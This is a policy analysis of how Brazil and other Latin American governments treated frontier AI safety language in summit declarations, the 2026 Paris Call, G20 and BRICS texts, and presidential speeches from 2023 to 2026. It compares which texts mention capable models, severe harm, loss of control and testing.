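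Neither the section nor the rest of the declaration has any of the four marks. The benchmarks in the Commons could in principle include tests for dangerous capabilities, but the endorsers did not mention such tests or the kind of model that would need them. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text, while "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not occur at all. The text also has no reference to Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

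The New Delhi text also omits several subjects that were in the Paris statement and that Latin American governments have pressed elsewhere, namely human rights, gender equality, the UN and the Global Digital Compact. Part of the inequality framing survives, because the endorsers recognised the importance of affordable access to AI for "all countries", but they wrote of spreading AI and did not mention inequality or a digital divide. They also "took note" of a charter on the democratic diffusion of AI and five other initiatives. In diplomatic usage, taking note of something means acknowledging that it exists, without necessarily approving of it.

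These cuts match the American objections that CSIS had reported a year earlier, which probably helps explain why both the United States and China endorsed the text. They also suited Paraguay, which a week earlier had joined the United States in voting against the Scientific Panel's membership. Paraguay and the United States then both endorsed the declaration on AI cooperation, which does not mention the panel.

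### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron launched the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, at a meeting at the Élysée on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The meeting was not one of the regular AI summits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that heads of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic joined the discussion by video. Governments and companies signed the same document but accepted different duties.

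All four marks are present in the text, published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They singled out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, together with the risks of "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Their main undertakings were these:

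- All signatories would publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository of testing tools.
- Developers would disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and support outside evaluators where appropriate.
- Developers would build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and while only their own staff were using it.
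- Governments would clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and give whistleblowers confidential channels.
- Governments and companies would share information about serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents", meaning cases in which a system escapes the direction of the people running it.

The Paris Call is more detailed than the Seoul statement on reporting incidents and shutting models down, but it is weaker on thresholds. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits and, unlike the ministers at Seoul, made no plan to propose any.

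The first list of governments, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. No Latin American government is on either list. The later version also includes "verification" among the urgent tasks, which the Canadian version does not. The Canadian government described the text as open to new endorsements, so Latin American governments could still sign.

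It is unclear whether Macron invited any government from the region. The published lists name only signatories, and not everyone who attended signed. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign. A government's absence from one list is also weak evidence of its position. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France did not join them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but seven weeks later Macron hosted his own call on much the same subject.

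### Did the region move, or did the agenda?

| Text | Frontier-safety marks | States on the list | Latin American states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | All four, without thresholds | 28 | Brazil, Chile |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | All four, with thresholds | 27 | Chile, Mexico |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | 58 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay |
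| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None | 90 | Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | All four, without thresholds | 9 | None |

The last column of the table makes Latin America look as if it is drifting away from frontier safety. Two of the region's governments endorsed each of the first two texts, which have the marks, and more endorsed the texts that lack them. None signed a later text with all four marks.

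Most of the pattern comes from the differing sizes of the lists. Latin American states made up about 7% of the endorsing countries at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris alike, and 11% at New Delhi, which is close to the region's share of UN membership. The French and Indian hosts invited far more governments than the British had, and the number of Latin American signatories grew roughly in proportion.

Among Latin American governments, only Brazil, Chile and Mexico had endorsed frontier-safety language at earlier summits, so only they could have moved away from it at Paris or New Delhi, at least in the summit record. The Paris statement was the first summit text Uruguay signed, and the New Delhi text was the first for Bolivia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala and Paraguay.

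Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 also endorsed the Paris statement and 26 endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Canada, Japan and the Netherlands endorsed the Paris statement in 2025, although it did not mention loss of control, and signed the Paris Call in 2026. Their later signatures suggest that they had not lost interest in frontier risks when they endorsed the Paris statement, so Brazil's endorsement is weak evidence that it had.

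The drafting of the Paris statement also suggests that the hosts set the terms. Three days before the summit opened, the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent national delegations the statement "to be adopted" there, with "a minor update in the title" (Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025)). Governments had negotiated the text beforehand, so the guests in Paris were mostly choosing whether to sign it. TEDIC thought that Latin America had been "largely absent" from the summit and that Chile, Brazil and Costa Rica had had minimal influence on its agenda. TEDIC's list of signatories is unreliable, but this judgement does not depend on the list, and TEDIC's director attended the summit.

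The hosts controlled the agenda, but the endorsers still bear some responsibility. Chile and Mexico had a specific plan on thresholds to defend, and neither is known to have objected when it disappeared. The UK declined to sign a text it thought too thin. A ministry that cared strongly about thresholds might have done the same, or signed and published a reservation. Most likely, frontier risk was never a high enough priority for either government to argue with the French over it, and the priorities in the Paris text were closer to what both governments wanted anyway.

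So far, the Paris Call does not show which of the two readings is right, even though this time a host offered frontier-safety language. Only five of the Bletchley countries are on the list of nine: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Germany, Australia and South Korea, the host of the Seoul summit, are missing, as are Brazil and Chile. If the list grows to several dozen governments and still includes none from Latin America, the case that the region has turned away will be much stronger.

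## Texts negotiated under Brazil's chairmanship: the G20 and BRICS

Most governments at the AI summits could only choose whether to sign a text whose subject the host had chosen. Brazil had the host's role twice, as chair of the G20 in 2024 and of BRICS in 2025, and both times it made unequal access to AI the main subject. The G20's digital ministers, meeting in Maceió in September 2024, and its leaders, meeting in Rio de Janeiro that November, adopted passages on AI with none of the four marks of frontier-safety language. The BRICS leaders' statement of July 2025 has one, in a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. The leaders' concern about AGI was that a few actors might control it.

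### What a chair controls

A G20 chair picks the year's themes, convenes the working groups, commissions background papers and writes first drafts. The main venue for AI was the Digital Economy Working Group, whose officials prepare the digital ministers' declaration. Brazil gave it four themes: connectivity, digital government, information integrity and AI. Information integrity, which covers disinformation and hate speech, was a new priority for the group. The Global Solutions Initiative, a network of think tanks, saw the agenda as a chance for Brazil to reassert its leadership on digital questions.

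As chair, Brazil also invited three international organisations to help with the drafting as "knowledge partners". The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, worked on connectivity, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, worked on digital identity. Brazil chose UNESCO for AI, although the G20's 2019 AI principles came from the OECD. This choice steered the work towards UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the only international text that Chile's government had credited with recognising the region's concerns.

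The G20 chair cannot impose wording, because the nineteen member countries, the EU and the African Union must all accept the final text. According to Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, the text leaves out points of disagreement. The chair can get around some disputes by issuing its own statement. In Maceió, some members wanted to raise Ukraine and Gaza and others thought the G20 was the wrong place for it, so Brazil described the disagreement in a separate chair's statement, issued in the presidency's name alone (G20, 2024). In July, Brazil had brokered an understanding that made joint ministerial texts possible again. The Brazilian government counted declarations from 12 of the 15 working groups on the diplomatic track, which had not happened since 2021, the year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

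Officials negotiated these non-binding texts carefully because they expected to reuse the wording. Daniel Cavalcanti of the communications ministry told Serpro, the state IT company, that the G20 was a place to build narratives and seek consensus, and that this improved an idea's chances in any other multilateral forum. He called this the tactical objective.

Brazil's aims are easier to see in the papers it wrote with UNESCO than in the consensus texts, which were limited to what other governments would accept. Those governments did not have to approve the UNESCO papers line by line.

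### How inequality became the AI heading

In 2023, under India's chairmanship, the G20 leaders' heading on AI was "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All", according to the University of Toronto's G20 Information Centre (2023). Brazil moved the emphasis from responsible use to how AI resources are distributed. G20 Brasil's *Digital Economy*, on the presidency's website, argued that debates on AI had focused on generative models and ethical use, and had not gone deep enough into "the concentration of capacities, datasets, and infrastructure in a few actors". This account of the debate omitted frontier safety, although Brazil had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration one month before it took the chair.

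Public discussion of the theme began on 17 April 2024, at a seminar in Brasília that the science ministry organised with UNESCO's support. In June, at a working-group meeting in São Luís, ministry adviser Renata Mielli shared a first draft on AI with the other members. She said in G20 Brasil's *G20 Radio Bulletin 111* (2024) that finding ways to bring developing countries into the global discussion was a priority for the government.

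The last round began in Maceió on 9 September. Ambassador Luciano Mazza of the foreign ministry reported that the main framework was almost finished but that members still had different perspectives on the details, according to G20 Brasil's *Brasil bets on digital inclusion to reduce inequalities* (2024). Two days later the group had reached consensus on all the themes, including AI (G20 Brasil, 2024), and the ministers adopted the declaration on 13 September. They kept Brazil's heading but added the word "inclusive", so that it read "Artificial Intelligence for inclusive sustainable development and inequality reduction".

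No government appears to have published the drafts. It is therefore impossible to tell from outside whether any delegation proposed wording on frontier models.

### The AI paragraphs of the Maceió declaration

The *Maceió Ministerial Declaration on Digital Inclusion for All*, from the G20 (2024), has 27 paragraphs, seven of them on AI.

The ministers began with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which they thought could spur growth and inclusive sustainable development. They reaffirmed the G20's AI principles and the UNESCO recommendation, and acknowledged two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, one sponsored by the United States and one on capacity building sponsored by China. Naming both was a simple way to keep both governments content. The ministers also committed to policies that are "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly", terms that together reflected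 nearly every position among them.

In paragraph 20 the ministers turned to Brazil's subject, recognising "the need to narrow the existing disparities" within countries and between developed and developing ones. They described AI as a tool in combating poverty and asked that systems draw on varied data so that they do not reinforce discrimination. The copy of the G20 (2024) declaration on the British government's website omits this paragraph and the annexes. It also has typing errors in its list of civil society groups, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than censorship.

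Paragraph 21 has most of the practical content. The ministers noted "with concern" that AI might widen digital divides within and between countries, and called for cooperation on capacity building, joint research, technology transfer and knowledge sharing. They wanted all countries to be able to use data and computing power, and they saw potential in open-source technologies. Technology transfer was to be "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", so a company that owns a patent or a model can refuse to share it. The ministers did not promise any money or a specific amount of computing power.

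The last two AI paragraphs are about reports and events. Elsewhere, the ministers' verbs show how far they had agreed to each background document. In paragraph 19 they "welcome" a short text on enabling resources for AI, which they had negotiated and attached as the fourth annex. Paragraph 21 records neutrally that the Brazilian presidency "presented" the longer toolkit from which much of that text came.

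The declaration has none of the four marks. The ministers did not single out powerful general-purpose models. Apart from bias and discrimination, the only danger they named in the AI paragraphs was that AI would widen digital divides. Elsewhere in the declaration they linked the loss of reliable information to instability, radicalisation and violent extremism, but there they were concerned with disinformation on platforms. They asked for human oversight of AI that moderates or generates content, which does not amount to a warning about loss of control, and they wanted such systems to be "auditable", without mentioning dangerous capabilities.

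The G20's consensus rule does not seem to explain the absence of a sentence on catastrophic harm. Fifteen of the group's nineteen countries, and the EU, had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration ten months earlier. The exceptions were Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa, and Mexico had since endorsed the more explicit Seoul statement. Russia could have blocked such a sentence, but there is no sign that anyone proposed one.

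### The papers Brazil wrote with UNESCO

The science ministry and UNESCO produced two long reports for the working group, with research help from NIC.br, which administers Brazil's internet domain. Both reports are based on questionnaires that Brazil sent to members and guest countries.

The first, the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Mapping the Development, Deployment and Adoption of AI for Enhanced Public Services* (2024), covers governments' uses of AI, including chatbots and facial recognition. Seventeen members and six guests answered, among them Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay but not Mexico. Nearly all respondents had a national AI strategy that dealt with ethics and inequality, but few had thorough ways of evaluating AI's risks to marginalised groups, and most had no body in charge of carrying out a public-sector AI strategy.

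The second is the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024). It adapts the UNESCO questionnaire that Chile had used for its own policy and adds questions about who has the technical and human resources to build AI. Governments assess themselves on six dimensions: national policies, infrastructure, research and education, law, social and cultural matters, and the workforce. The indicators include data centres, supercomputers, patents, privacy laws and the share of women in technical fields. Brazil's officials said they did not mean to rank countries. None of the six dimensions covers a government's ability to test powerful models or respond if one causes serious harm, so a country with a good AI safety institute would get no particular credit for it.

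The fourth annex of the Maceió declaration reuses the toolkit's structure and many of its sentences, so comparing the two shows what changed when other governments had a say.

| Subject | Toolkit, by Brazil and UNESCO | Annex 4, agreed by all members |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the resources | "Concentrated markets", with a few big corporations and countries in the lead | "Not all countries have access to key enabling resources" |
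| Research and patents | "An important concentration emerges" | Innovation capacity "differs across countries" |
| Third priority | "Digital and AI autonomy" | "Digital and AI empowerment" |
| Rules | Regulatory frameworks that let nations manage their digital infrastructure independently | "Agile innovation-friendly" governance frameworks |
| Help for poorer countries | Equitable access to datasets and computing power | Targeted support to bridge divides and improve resources |

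Brazil had given the concentration of AI in a few hands as its reason for choosing the theme, but the word "concentration" is missing from the annex and from the declaration's AI paragraphs. "Autonomy", which the toolkit defined as a nation's capacity to build AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and businesses, became "empowerment". The governments whose companies hold most of the world's chips and models had the clearest motive to ask for these changes, though no record shows who did. Some of the original idea remains, since the members agreed to improve countries' "capacity to determine their own digital and AI future". The toolkit had already partly made this compromise, as its recommendation uses "empowerment" under a heading about autonomy.

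The negotiators removed much that Brazil wanted, but there was no frontier-safety language for them to remove. The toolkit's introduction, findings and recommendations contain none either. Brazil, as chair, is therefore primarily responsible for the omission.

The summary of the April seminar, the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development*, lists dangers including the emergence of general-purpose AI, the use of AI by terrorist groups and conflict between nations. Brazilian officials put the list under the heading of digital sovereignty, as possible results of countries neglecting their control over AI. Five months later the ministers left all three out of their text.

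### What the engagement groups asked for

Each G20 chair works with "engagement groups" that represent parts of society. On 10 September 2024, three days before the ministers met, four of these groups published a joint declaration on AI: the C20 (civil society), L20 (trade unions), T20 (think tanks) and W20 (women's organisations). They hoped a shared position would carry more weight than four separate ones, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation, had co-organised the June event in São Luís where drafting began. The business group was not part of the joint declaration and issued its own position, B20 Brasil's *Inteligência Artificial em benefício da humanidade* (2024).

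Much of the *São Luís Declaration* (2024), by the C20, L20, T20 and W20, is close to the Brazilian presidency's view. The groups wanted investment in infrastructure, development aid for countries that lack it, collective bargaining over AI at work, and intellectual property reform. They based their approach to data on "data justice", defined as avoiding discrimination and acknowledging unequal power between countries. The T20's task force had already worked with this idea, according to the essay *Transformação Digital Inclusiva* (2024).

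The groups went further on advanced AI, though, than any government text from Brazil's G20 year. They cited the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's Hiroshima process, which has a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. They called on developers to "publicly report the capabilities and limitations of advanced AI models and systems", under rules with independent oversight. For high-risk applications, they wanted compulsory disclosure of impact assessments, external audits and data access for qualified researchers. They also asked the G20 to support a UN scientific panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and based in a country of the Global South.

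The reporting demand has the first mark and comes close to the fourth, since a developer can hardly report a model's capabilities without testing them. The groups justified disclosure by fairness, accountability and rights, and did not mention catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control. Still, trade unionists and feminist organisations had included advanced models in a text about inequality without apparent difficulty.

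The ministers acknowledged the "valuable inputs" of the engagement groups and named six of them, but not the L20. They did not mention Bletchley, advanced models or a scientific panel.

### What the leaders kept in Rio

The *G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration* (G20, 2024), from the summit of 18 and 19 November 2024, has three paragraphs on AI out of 85. They are in the part on the reform of global institutions, after the passage on trade. Near the beginning, the leaders described their year's work as "placing inequality, in all its dimensions, at the center of the G20 agenda". But the heading over the AI paragraphs is only "Artificial Intelligence" instead of Brazil's longer title, and the word "inequality" does not appear under it. An earlier paragraph on digital inclusion contains a related promise to use digital and emerging technologies to reduce inequalities.

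The leaders kept the concern about "growing digital divides within and between countries", the call for capacity building and the two sets of principles from UNESCO and the G20. They dropped computing power and open source, and moved voluntary technology transfer to a paragraph on research in general. They also reused older wording. One of the main sentences, which promises to unlock the potential of AI, share its benefits equitably and mitigate its risks, comes almost word for word from the Indian summit's text, as quoted in the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024). Reusing agreed language is the safest way to reach consensus, but it left less room for the chair's own ideas.

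The leaders also mentioned generative AI, which the ministers had left out of their AI paragraphs, and said that they would be mindful of its challenges. This is the nearest they came to the first mark, but it falls short because generative AI includes small image and text tools, and the leaders did not say that the most capable models needed different treatment. They listed safety and "appropriate human oversight" among a dozen things to address but did not mention severe harm, misaligned systems or tests, so the passage meets none of the marks.

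In the second AI paragraph, which is about workers, the leaders encouraged employers to consult staff when introducing digital technologies, and welcomed the labour ministers' decision to write guidelines for AI at work. Blanchet (2024), in *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, credits the trade unions and social movements with getting this into the text. This is plausible, since the unions had campaigned for it all year. Blanchet is less reliable on the text itself, because he wrongly says the leaders cited a human-rights declaration by Mercosur, the South American trade bloc.

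The governments of Mexico and Argentina also endorsed these paragraphs by accepting the declaration. Mexico's had endorsed a summit text on frontier risks that May. Argentina's, under President Javier Milei, had endorsed no summit text, but it joined a consensus that recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation. This is weak evidence of what Milei's government thought about AI, since the three paragraphs were a tiny part of a declaration on hunger, tax and war, and refusing them would have meant a dispute over the rest of the text.

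### The BRICS statement of July 2025

Eight months later Brazil hosted the BRICS summit, also in Rio, with partners less likely to object to talk of autonomy. The eleven BRICS members included China, India, Russia, South Africa, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. BRICS also works by consensus, a commitment its leaders repeated in the *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the summit's general text. On 6 July the leaders also issued a separate *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

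In the general declaration, as quoted by TASS, the leaders hoped that AI would boost development towards "a more prosperous future", while the same sentence in the AI statement ends in "a more equitable future". According to the chair's own account by D'Auria, both documents were endorsed by Malaysia and by Bolivia and Cuba, which were partner countries rather than full members. Neither Bolivia nor Cuba had endorsed an AI summit text by then.

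The statement has an introduction and 21 short paragraphs, each with a slogan for a title. The first is "The United Nations is Central to Global AI Governance". The leaders wanted to avoid "fragmentation and duplication" of governance efforts "at all costs", and thought that the spread of initiatives might widen a legitimacy gap. They named no initiative. The invitation-only AI summits are an obvious candidate, although Brazil, China and India had all endorsed the Paris statement five months earlier and India was due to host the next summit.

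The third paragraph joins digital sovereignty to the right to development, which the leaders took to mean that every country may write its own AI rules, build its own research capacity and pursue "technological autonomy". The G20 had recast this idea as empowerment, but in the BRICS text it appears near the start.

Much of the middle of the text concerns fair access. The leaders said that all countries, whatever their stage of development, have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". They wanted cooperation to open access to the technology and its "critical components", a phrase that would cover advanced chips, and to remove barriers to research finance. They asked for a balance between property rights and the public interest, including the international transfer of technology, and did not repeat the G20's word "voluntary". They also wanted protection against AI's unauthorised use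 of copyrighted work, and fair payment for it. They said technical standards should not keep small firms and poor countries out of the market.

They encouraged open-source development so that researchers could "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems, and they favoured open foundation models that need few resources. Agência Brasil, the public news agency, headlined its report *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025). The chair's website led instead with President Lula's attack on millionaires' control of AI and with access for countries at every level of development (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

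### Wording on risk, and the AGI paragraph

Paragraph 19 of the 21 is devoted to safety. In it, the leaders agreed to address "both immediate and long-term risks in accordance with national policies and security considerations", but did not describe any long-term risk. They were more specific about misuse, asking developers to design systems that help to detect and prevent "fraud, computer attacks, cybercrimes, or data manipulation". The ministers in Seoul had instead named chemical and biological weapons when discussing misuse.

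In other paragraphs the leaders warned about realistic fake content that might manipulate opinion and incite unrest, and about job losses, biased systems and people relying too much on AI to think for them. They wanted "ultimate authority and oversight from humans". This is firmer than the usual call for human oversight, but the leaders presented it as a principle for using AI as a tool and never suggested that a system might escape that authority or pursue its own aims. It might count as the third mark only on a generous reading. The leaders asked for audits to catch bias, but not for tests of powerful models, and they set no thresholds.

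The twentieth paragraph, "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI", does have the first mark, because AGI is by definition a highly capable general-purpose system, although the leaders seem to have placed it in the future. They called for ethical research and responsible deployment, "with a view to helping accelerate economic growth", above all in developing countries. They urged prudence because AGI controlled by only a few actors might widen inequality and lead to "new forms of technological dependence".

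The BRICS leaders wanted a "prudent" approach to AGI because poor countries might have to rent it from rich ones. Frontier-safety advocates, whose concerns the Bletchley text reflects, want caution because AGI might act against its makers' wishes or give small groups the means to kill large numbers of people. The BRICS text, drafted under Brazil's chairmanship, addressed the most powerful AI systems as part of the inequality framing.

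The statement covers civil uses only, as the Paris statement did, and here too that limit does not account for the missing marks.

### With and without Western consent

| | G20 ministers, September 2024 | G20 leaders, November 2024 | BRICS leaders, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-safety marks | None | None | One: AGI |
| United Nations | Two of its AI resolutions acknowledged | A role "alongside other existing fora" | "Central" |
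| National control of AI | "Empowerment", in an annex | Not in the AI paragraphs | "Digital sovereignty" and the right to development |
| Technology transfer | Voluntary, on mutually agreed terms | The same, for research in general | No such condition |
| Concentration of AI in a few hands | Not in the AI text | Not in the AI text | Yes, in the AGI paragraph |

The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU members had to agree to the two G20 declarations but had no say in the BRICS statement. These governments were the main promoters of frontier safety in 2024, yet the G20 declarations contain less language on it than the BRICS statement does, so their consent is not what brings such language into an international text. Either the Western delegations did not ask for it in Maceió and Rio, or they asked and gave up. It is more likely that they did not ask, because they had the AI summits for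 that purpose and the G20 texts read like a negotiation over trade and development.

The BRICS statement, negotiated without the United States and Britain, includes sovereignty, a central role for the UN and technology transfer without conditions, which makes their influence on the G20 texts easier to see. China and Russia have long argued for state control of the digital sphere, so not all of these points can be attributed to Brazil. But the seminar summary and the toolkit show that Brazilian officials were already writing about digital sovereignty and AI autonomy in 2024, for readers that included the US and British governments. The BRICS statement is closer than the G20 declarations to Brazil's own earlier statements.

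The shift from no marks to one is too small to support much of a theory. Companies and journalists were talking about AGI far more in mid-2025 than a year before, and any group writing then might have mentioned it. The government that proposed the paragraph has also not been publicly identified. Six BRICS members had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. If any of them wanted to carry over its language on control or catastrophic harm, they did not succeed, and BRICS has no Western members that could have resisted it.

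### The case for the inequality framing

The Brazilian presidency made its argument most fully in the summary of the April 2024 seminar. It argued that AI depends on data centres, fast computers and large datasets, and that a few companies own most of these resources. About 80% of data centres are in developed countries, and the gap in high-performance computing is even wider. Countries without these resources may end up supplying raw data to the Global North and buying back the finished systems. The longer this lasts, the harder it is for them to catch up, because skilled people leave for countries that have the resources.

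A second theme is whom the technology serves. Brazil has about 274 indigenous languages, which developers of speech recognition have mostly ignored. A model that works badly for a population will give it worse services, even if its makers consider it safe.

The officials therefore asked governments to distinguish between AI that is "futuristic, highly connected, super intelligent" and expensive, and AI "focused on real needs" such as farming, medical care and disaster management. They also found existing governance proposals one-sided because each addressed only some of the issues, such as existential risk, human autonomy or other ethical questions. They wanted "positive governance", which would spread the benefits of AI as well as prevent harm. Writing for the T20's task force, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues make a similar case in *Exploring Opportunities in the Digital Economy and AI at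 the G20*, which presents risk management as a way to keep AI from reinforcing social inequality.

A government whose citizens lack internet access has good grounds for putting connectivity ahead of misalignment, and one third of the world's population was offline when the ministers met in Maceió. The presidency's officials mentioned existential risk but treated it as one partial concern among several.

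Severe harms from AI would not be confined to the countries that have data centres. A pathogen designed with a model's help in one country would spread to countries that have no models, and it would do most damage where hospitals are weakest. A fairer share of AI would not protect those countries. Nobody appears to have put this obvious objection to the Brazilian chair in public. Some of the remedies might also add to the danger. Both the G20 ministers and the BRICS leaders favoured open-source AI, but once a developer has released a powerful model openly, nobody can recall it or reliably keep its safeguards in place. Neither group mentioned the trade-off between wider access and this risk.

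The BRICS statement does offer a counterargument, that outsiders can inspect and audit open systems. This is a good reply to concerns about hidden bias or defects, but a much weaker one to concerns about users who want the model to do harm.

The chair's approach is better defended as a response to concentration. If AGI is dangerous in the wrong hands, it is also dangerous in the hands of two or three companies, so a chair that works against concentration is working on safety. The BRICS leaders came close to this argument in their AGI paragraph, but discussed only dependence and inequality. The argument does not cover the case that worries safety researchers most, in which the system does not do what its owners want, whoever they are.

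A defender could also say that the G20 left severe risks to the AI summits, which were set up to deal with them. No Brazilian official is known to have said so. The argument would be awkward for Brazil to make. It endorsed nothing at the Seoul summit, where the other governments went furthest in addressing those risks, and a year later it chaired BRICS, which wanted to end the duplication of forums and bring AI governance to the UN.

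The Seoul ministers' statement had shown that the framing did not require the omission. Lack of space does not explain it either, since the BRICS leaders' 21-paragraph text from Rio included copyright, waste management and AI's use of energy and water.

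## What presidents and ministers said in speeches

A president's speech does not need other delegations' agreement, as a joint text does. On 13 September 2024 the G20's digital ministers, chaired by Brazil, adopted paragraphs on AI that did not mention its concentration in a few hands. Eleven days later President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the UN General Assembly of an "unprecedented concentration" in the hands of a few people and companies, based in even fewer countries.

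Lula and his foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, repeated this complaint until 2026. They blamed a few firms, and the countries that host them, for much of the risk from AI, and they wanted governments to agree on rules at the UN. Neither appears to have warned that a system might escape human control or asked for tests of the most capable models. Gustavo Petro, Colombia's president until August 2026, spoke more pessimistically about AI.

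| Speaker and occasion | Dangers named | Who or what was to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lula, G7, June 2024 | Concentration, wider asymmetries, use in war | A few people and firms in fewer countries | Governance in which every state has a seat |
| Lula, UN General Assembly, September 2024 | An "oligopoly of knowledge", use in war | The same | Global governance |
| Petro, UN, September 2024 | Destruction of democracy, social control, energy use | Unchecked development | Global reflection on responsible AI |
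| Vieira, Paris, February 2025 | Harm to democratic systems | "A few actors" without controls | An inclusive process involving the UN |
| Petro, United Arab Emirates, 2025 | Overproduction, displacement | Automation | Human creativity, protection for workers |
| Lula, UN General Assembly, September 2025 | AI risks in general | Hidden interests opposed to regulating platforms | Multilateral governance under the Global Digital Compact |
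| Lula, New Delhi, February 2026 | Disinformation, hate speech, crimes against women and children, autonomous weapons | Large technology firms and their business model | Governance centred on the UN |
| Lula, UN General Assembly, September 2026 | "A race with no ethical boundaries" | A handful of technology companies | Regulation, without bypassing the UN |

### Lula at the G7 and the General Assembly

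Lula spoke as a guest at the G7 summit in Italy on 14 June 2024. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, published the full text. Nine of the speech's roughly forty sentences deal with AI and the concentration of digital power, and the rest cover Africa, hunger, taxes, Gaza and Ukraine.

Lula called an inclusive digital revolution and the fight against climate change "existential dilemmas of our time". In writing on frontier safety, "existential" usually refers to threats to humanity's survival. He used it about making the digital revolution inclusive, and nothing else in the passage suggests a danger of that size. He also wanted AI to be "safe, transparent and emancipatory", but did not say what it should be safe from. (The Portuguese word, *segura*, can also mean "secure".) The only concrete danger he named was war, and he said AI should "above all" be a tool for peace.

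Later in the same speech, Lula argued for a tax on the super-rich, saying that an excessive concentration of power and income puts democracy at risk. He applied the same argument to the AI industry, which may be why his position on AI changed so little over the next two years.

He proposed international governance "in which all States have a seat", in the translation by The Brazilian Report (2024). In the same article, he asks for an AI "[regulatory framework]" with the face of the Global South, but the editors added the bracketed words. In the Portuguese text, he wanted AI itself to have that face, to support cultural and linguistic diversity, and to develop poorer countries' digital economies. He was asking for a share in making the technology, which regulation alone would not provide.

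At the General Assembly in September 2024, Lula repeated the sentence on concentration almost word for word. As quoted in O Jacaré (2024), he added the phrase "oligopoly of knowledge" and asked for "emancipatory" AI, but dropped the words "safe, transparent" before it. That omission alone is weak evidence that his position had changed. The context was also different, because he had just defended a state's right to make and enforce rules on its own territory, including online. Brazil's Supreme Court had blocked the social network X at the end of August, and much of the audience would have had that dispute in mind.

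In the two other years he said less about AI. His speech of September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley, was mainly about the environment, judging by the report in Congresso em Foco. In 2025 he spoke at more length about online platforms than about AI, and wanted the law to reach fraud, human trafficking, paedophilia and attacks on democracy there. In his one sentence on AI, he promised to build multilateral governance "to mitigate the risks of artificial intelligence", according to Rev's English transcript, but did not say which risks. The Brazilian think tank CEBRI (2025) listed AI among the central themes of that year's General Assembly session, beside climate change, nuclear deterrence, Gaza and Ukraine.

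### Vieira in Paris, Lula in New Delhi

On a governance panel at the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, Vieira said the AI revolution could have serious consequences for democratic systems if left "without controls in the hands of a few actors". O Mundo Diplomático carried the foreign ministry's account. Vieira meant that public authorities might fail to control the companies, though an English reader could take his words as a warning that companies might lose control of their models.

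Readers may disagree about whether "serious consequences for democratic systems" amounts to severe harm, the second of the four marks. Vieira linked the harm to who owns the technology and did not mention its capabilities. He asked for a process that includes bodies such as the UN and gives developing countries adequate representation. Brazil did fairly well on this point in Paris, since the final statement reaffirmed the plans for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

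Lula's speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 was about AI throughout and contained his longest list of its dangers. He credited the technology with gains in industry, public services, medicine, and food and energy security, but said it could also feed hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and femicide, according to ANBA, a Brazilian-Arab news agency. LatestLY, an Indian news site, reports that he also listed autonomous weapons and the exploitation of workers. The summary published by the Brazilian government (2026) begins with the effect of AI-manipulated disinformation on elections and includes the line that most reports repeated: "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination".

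People already inflict most of these harms on each other, and cheaper, better software makes that easier. Lula blamed the companies' business model, which in his view depends on exploiting personal data and on sensational content that radicalises voters. This is essentially a theory about social media, extended to AI. It explains a flood of fake videos before an election quite well, but it is much less useful for understanding a model that helps somebody break into a power grid, because no advertising revenue depends on that.

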